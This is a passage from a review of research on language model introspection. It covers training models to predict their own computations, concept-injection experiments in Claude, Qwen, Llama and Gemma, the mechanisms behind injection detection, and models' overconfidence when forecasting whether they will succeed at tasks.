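Whether a model introspects also depends on how introspection is defined. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. Their example is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model that has just written a bizarre sentence about unicorns can guess that its temperature was high,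 but so can anyone who reads the sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that models in these experiments predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'. Re-execution is not introspection by this definition either, because anyone with a copy of the model can run it with the same amount of computation.

### Training models to explain their own computations

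Binder and colleagues asked models only about their outputs. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) also asked about activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. They found the correct answers by examining and altering the target model from outside, then trained models to give those answers on three tasks.

- The researchers gave the model a pattern of activations and asked what kind of input produces it, such as the names of cities.

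- They replaced some of the target's activations on "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of", and the model had to predict whether and how the output would change.

- They added a hint, such as "Hint: B", to a multiple-choice question and asked whether the target's answer would change without it.

On the last two tasks, the target was Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and the control was a Llama model of about the same size. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were completely correct.

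| Task | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | Llama after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activations | 5.0% | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Removed hint | 8.9% | 83.4% | 58.1% |

The first task gives more reason for doubt. Its target was Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 76.2 out of 100 at describing its own activation patterns. At describing the same patterns, its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0, a version of the target trained further to follow instructions scored 77.1, and Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 70B scored between 63.9 and 74.1, depending on how the researchers translated the target's activations into its format.

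Li and colleagues treat this as evidence of privileged access. But if close relatives do as well as the target, the advantage seems to come from a shared format rather than from being the same model. Qwen's lead in predicting the effect of replaced activations may have the same source, because that task also feeds the target's activations into the predictor. The hint task uses only text, so Qwen's 25-point lead there is the paper's best evidence for privileged access. However, the control was a Llama model, so we don't know how well a close relative of Qwen would have done.

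A later study, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), came to the opposite conclusion with Qwen3-8B and the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B. It trained each model to judge yes-or-no claims about how its behavior would change if something in the prompt changed. Both models improved substantially, even on prompts from a source they had not trained on, but neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. The difference in questions may explain the disagreement, but there is no good account yet of which questions give a model an advantage in predicting itself.

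*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour. They helped more than explanations from models in other families, including stronger ones. Some of this advantage may be due to written reasoning that only the model itself had, but it also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which do not write out such reasoning. Since all the outside explanations came from different families, similarity could explain this result as well.

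### Injecting a concept into the activations

Another kind of experiment alters a model's activations and tests whether the model reports the change. The prompt stays the same, so an outsider who sees only the prompt cannot detect the change. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which first appeared in October 2025.

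To inject the concept "bread", a researcher records the model's activations on text about bread and subtracts its activations on neutral text. The difference is a list of numbers that represents bread. The researcher multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at one layer, while asking the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They sometimes reported an injection in their opening words, before the concept could have shown up in their own text. Lindsey warns that the models may have invented the rest of what they said about the experience.

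Naming the injected concept is less impressive than detecting the injection, because adding "bread" to a model's activations makes the model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it detects the change.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) separated the two abilities by repeating the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The figures below exclude incoherent replies and come from the best layer for each measure.

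| Model | Detected an injection | Named the concept | False alarms without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

There were so few trials without an injection that a false-alarm rate of several per cent could easily have gone unnoticed. At the worst layers, the models detected only about 4% of injections.

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen already gives "apple" a 97% probability when told "Name a word", but Llama gives it only 0.01%, so a general tendency to say the word does not fully explain the result. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant. Lederman and Mahowald found no sign that they were related to the injected concept.

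The timing also suggests that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often at the later layers. Continuing the injection seems to eventually push some guesses towards the right word.

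Injection can also make a model agree with strange suggestions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where this did not happen. Even at one of those layers, under strong injection, Qwen claimed in 29% of cases to feel as though it had hands and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than it made either of these claims, which is some evidence that it can detect them, but the headline detection rate probably overstates how often it does.

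#### The mechanism in Gemma 3

Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues looked for the cause of such reports in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), mainly in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They found that the model answers "no" by default because of patterns in its later layers, which they call gates. Patterns in the layers soon after the injection respond to unusual activations and suppress the gates. Different concepts set off different early patterns that act on the same gates. The model names the concept by a largely separate process in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

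The ability to tell injections from ordinary trials came from later training. Before its developers trained it to act as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The finished model gave no false alarms. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, the ability appeared when training began to use pairs of better and worse answers, after training to imitate good answers had failed to produce it.

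The same later training seems to hide some of the ability. When Macar and colleagues edited Gemma's activations to remove the direction associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. They think this happened because training had taught the model to deny having thoughts.

The prompt also affects accuracy. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) found that giving Llama 70B a document about introspection reduced its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while a similar document raised Qwen-32B's accuracy.

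#### How easy the information is to find

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences had received an injection, so that a tendency to say "yes" could not help. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The researchers compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe, a very simple program that takes a weighted sum of the activations.

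Early in OLMo's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model was no better than chance. By the end of pretraining, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even before any training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time.

The injection therefore leaves an obvious mark, and the model only has to learn to report it, which is much easier than explaining how it reached a conclusion. The score also depended heavily on the set-up. When the injection was at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished base model located it in only 37.7% of cases. Macar and colleagues' finding that models without assistant training cannot detect injections may likewise hold only for the yes-or-no question.

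### Forecasts of success

Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reports that every model tested was overconfident when predicting whether it would succeed at a task, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. For example, a model that gives a 90% chance of success to tasks it completes and 80% to tasks it fails ranks them perfectly, but its forecasts for the failures are far too high.

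Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, except among Claude models. In tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along, and models that write out their reasoning did no better than those that don't. After seeing examples of their own failures, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions, but others did not.

The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts. For example, suppose a model earns one dollar if it succeeds at a task and loses one dollar if it fails. A model that believes it has a 70% chance of success should accept the task, but if its true chance is 40%, it will lose 20 cents on average because its forecast was too high.

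*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found the same overconfidence in agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It concludes that models' tendency to favor their own work when judging it does not explain the overconfidence.

Such forecasts are useful if they are accurate, but accuracy alone would not demonstrate privileged access, because another model could read the same task and judge its difficulty just as well. Binder and colleagues mention an early comparison of this kind, which tested models about as capable as GPT-3 on factual questions and found mixed but generally positive results for self-prediction.

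### Smaller models as predictors of larger ones

There is little direct evidence on whether a smaller model can predict a larger one. The closest case is Llama 70B, which predicted the stronger GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, though OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself before it was trained to do so was slightly lower, at 32.6%. That was only a little better than always guessing the most common answer, so Llama had learned something about GPT-4o, but not much.

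Llama 70B, although it is larger, also described the activations of Llama 3.1 8B less accurately than the 8B model itself did, even with the better translation. In Song and colleagues' experiments, one model's replies agreed best with another's probabilities when both models were large. Resemblance seems to matter at least as much as size, so a small model trained to imitate a particular large one might do better than one would expect from these figures.

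### Why memory does not explain the failures

The tasks that these models failed need very little memory. A film review of a few hundred tokens takes up a tiny part of a context window. Generating the review would reveal its sentiment, but Binder and colleagues did not allow this re-execution. Their models were probably limited by the amount of work that fits into one pass. This is uncertain, because a model might guess the sentiment of its review from the film's name.

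Training also changed the results without adding memory to the models. Qwen3-8B's score on the hint task rose from 8.9% to 83.4% with the same number of weights. A memory limit would have applied equally before and after. In OLMo, the activations already contained the location of the injection when the model could not report it, so storage was not the obstacle. Overconfidence has even less to do with memory, since a program could correct much of it by subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast.

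The failures are therefore not evidence for the theorems about finite machines, which would hold even if every model had passed every test. The successes do not contradict the theorems, because a model that predicts one character of its answer is not tracking its complete state, and a model that is right half the time is far from the perfect predictor that the diagonal argument rules out.
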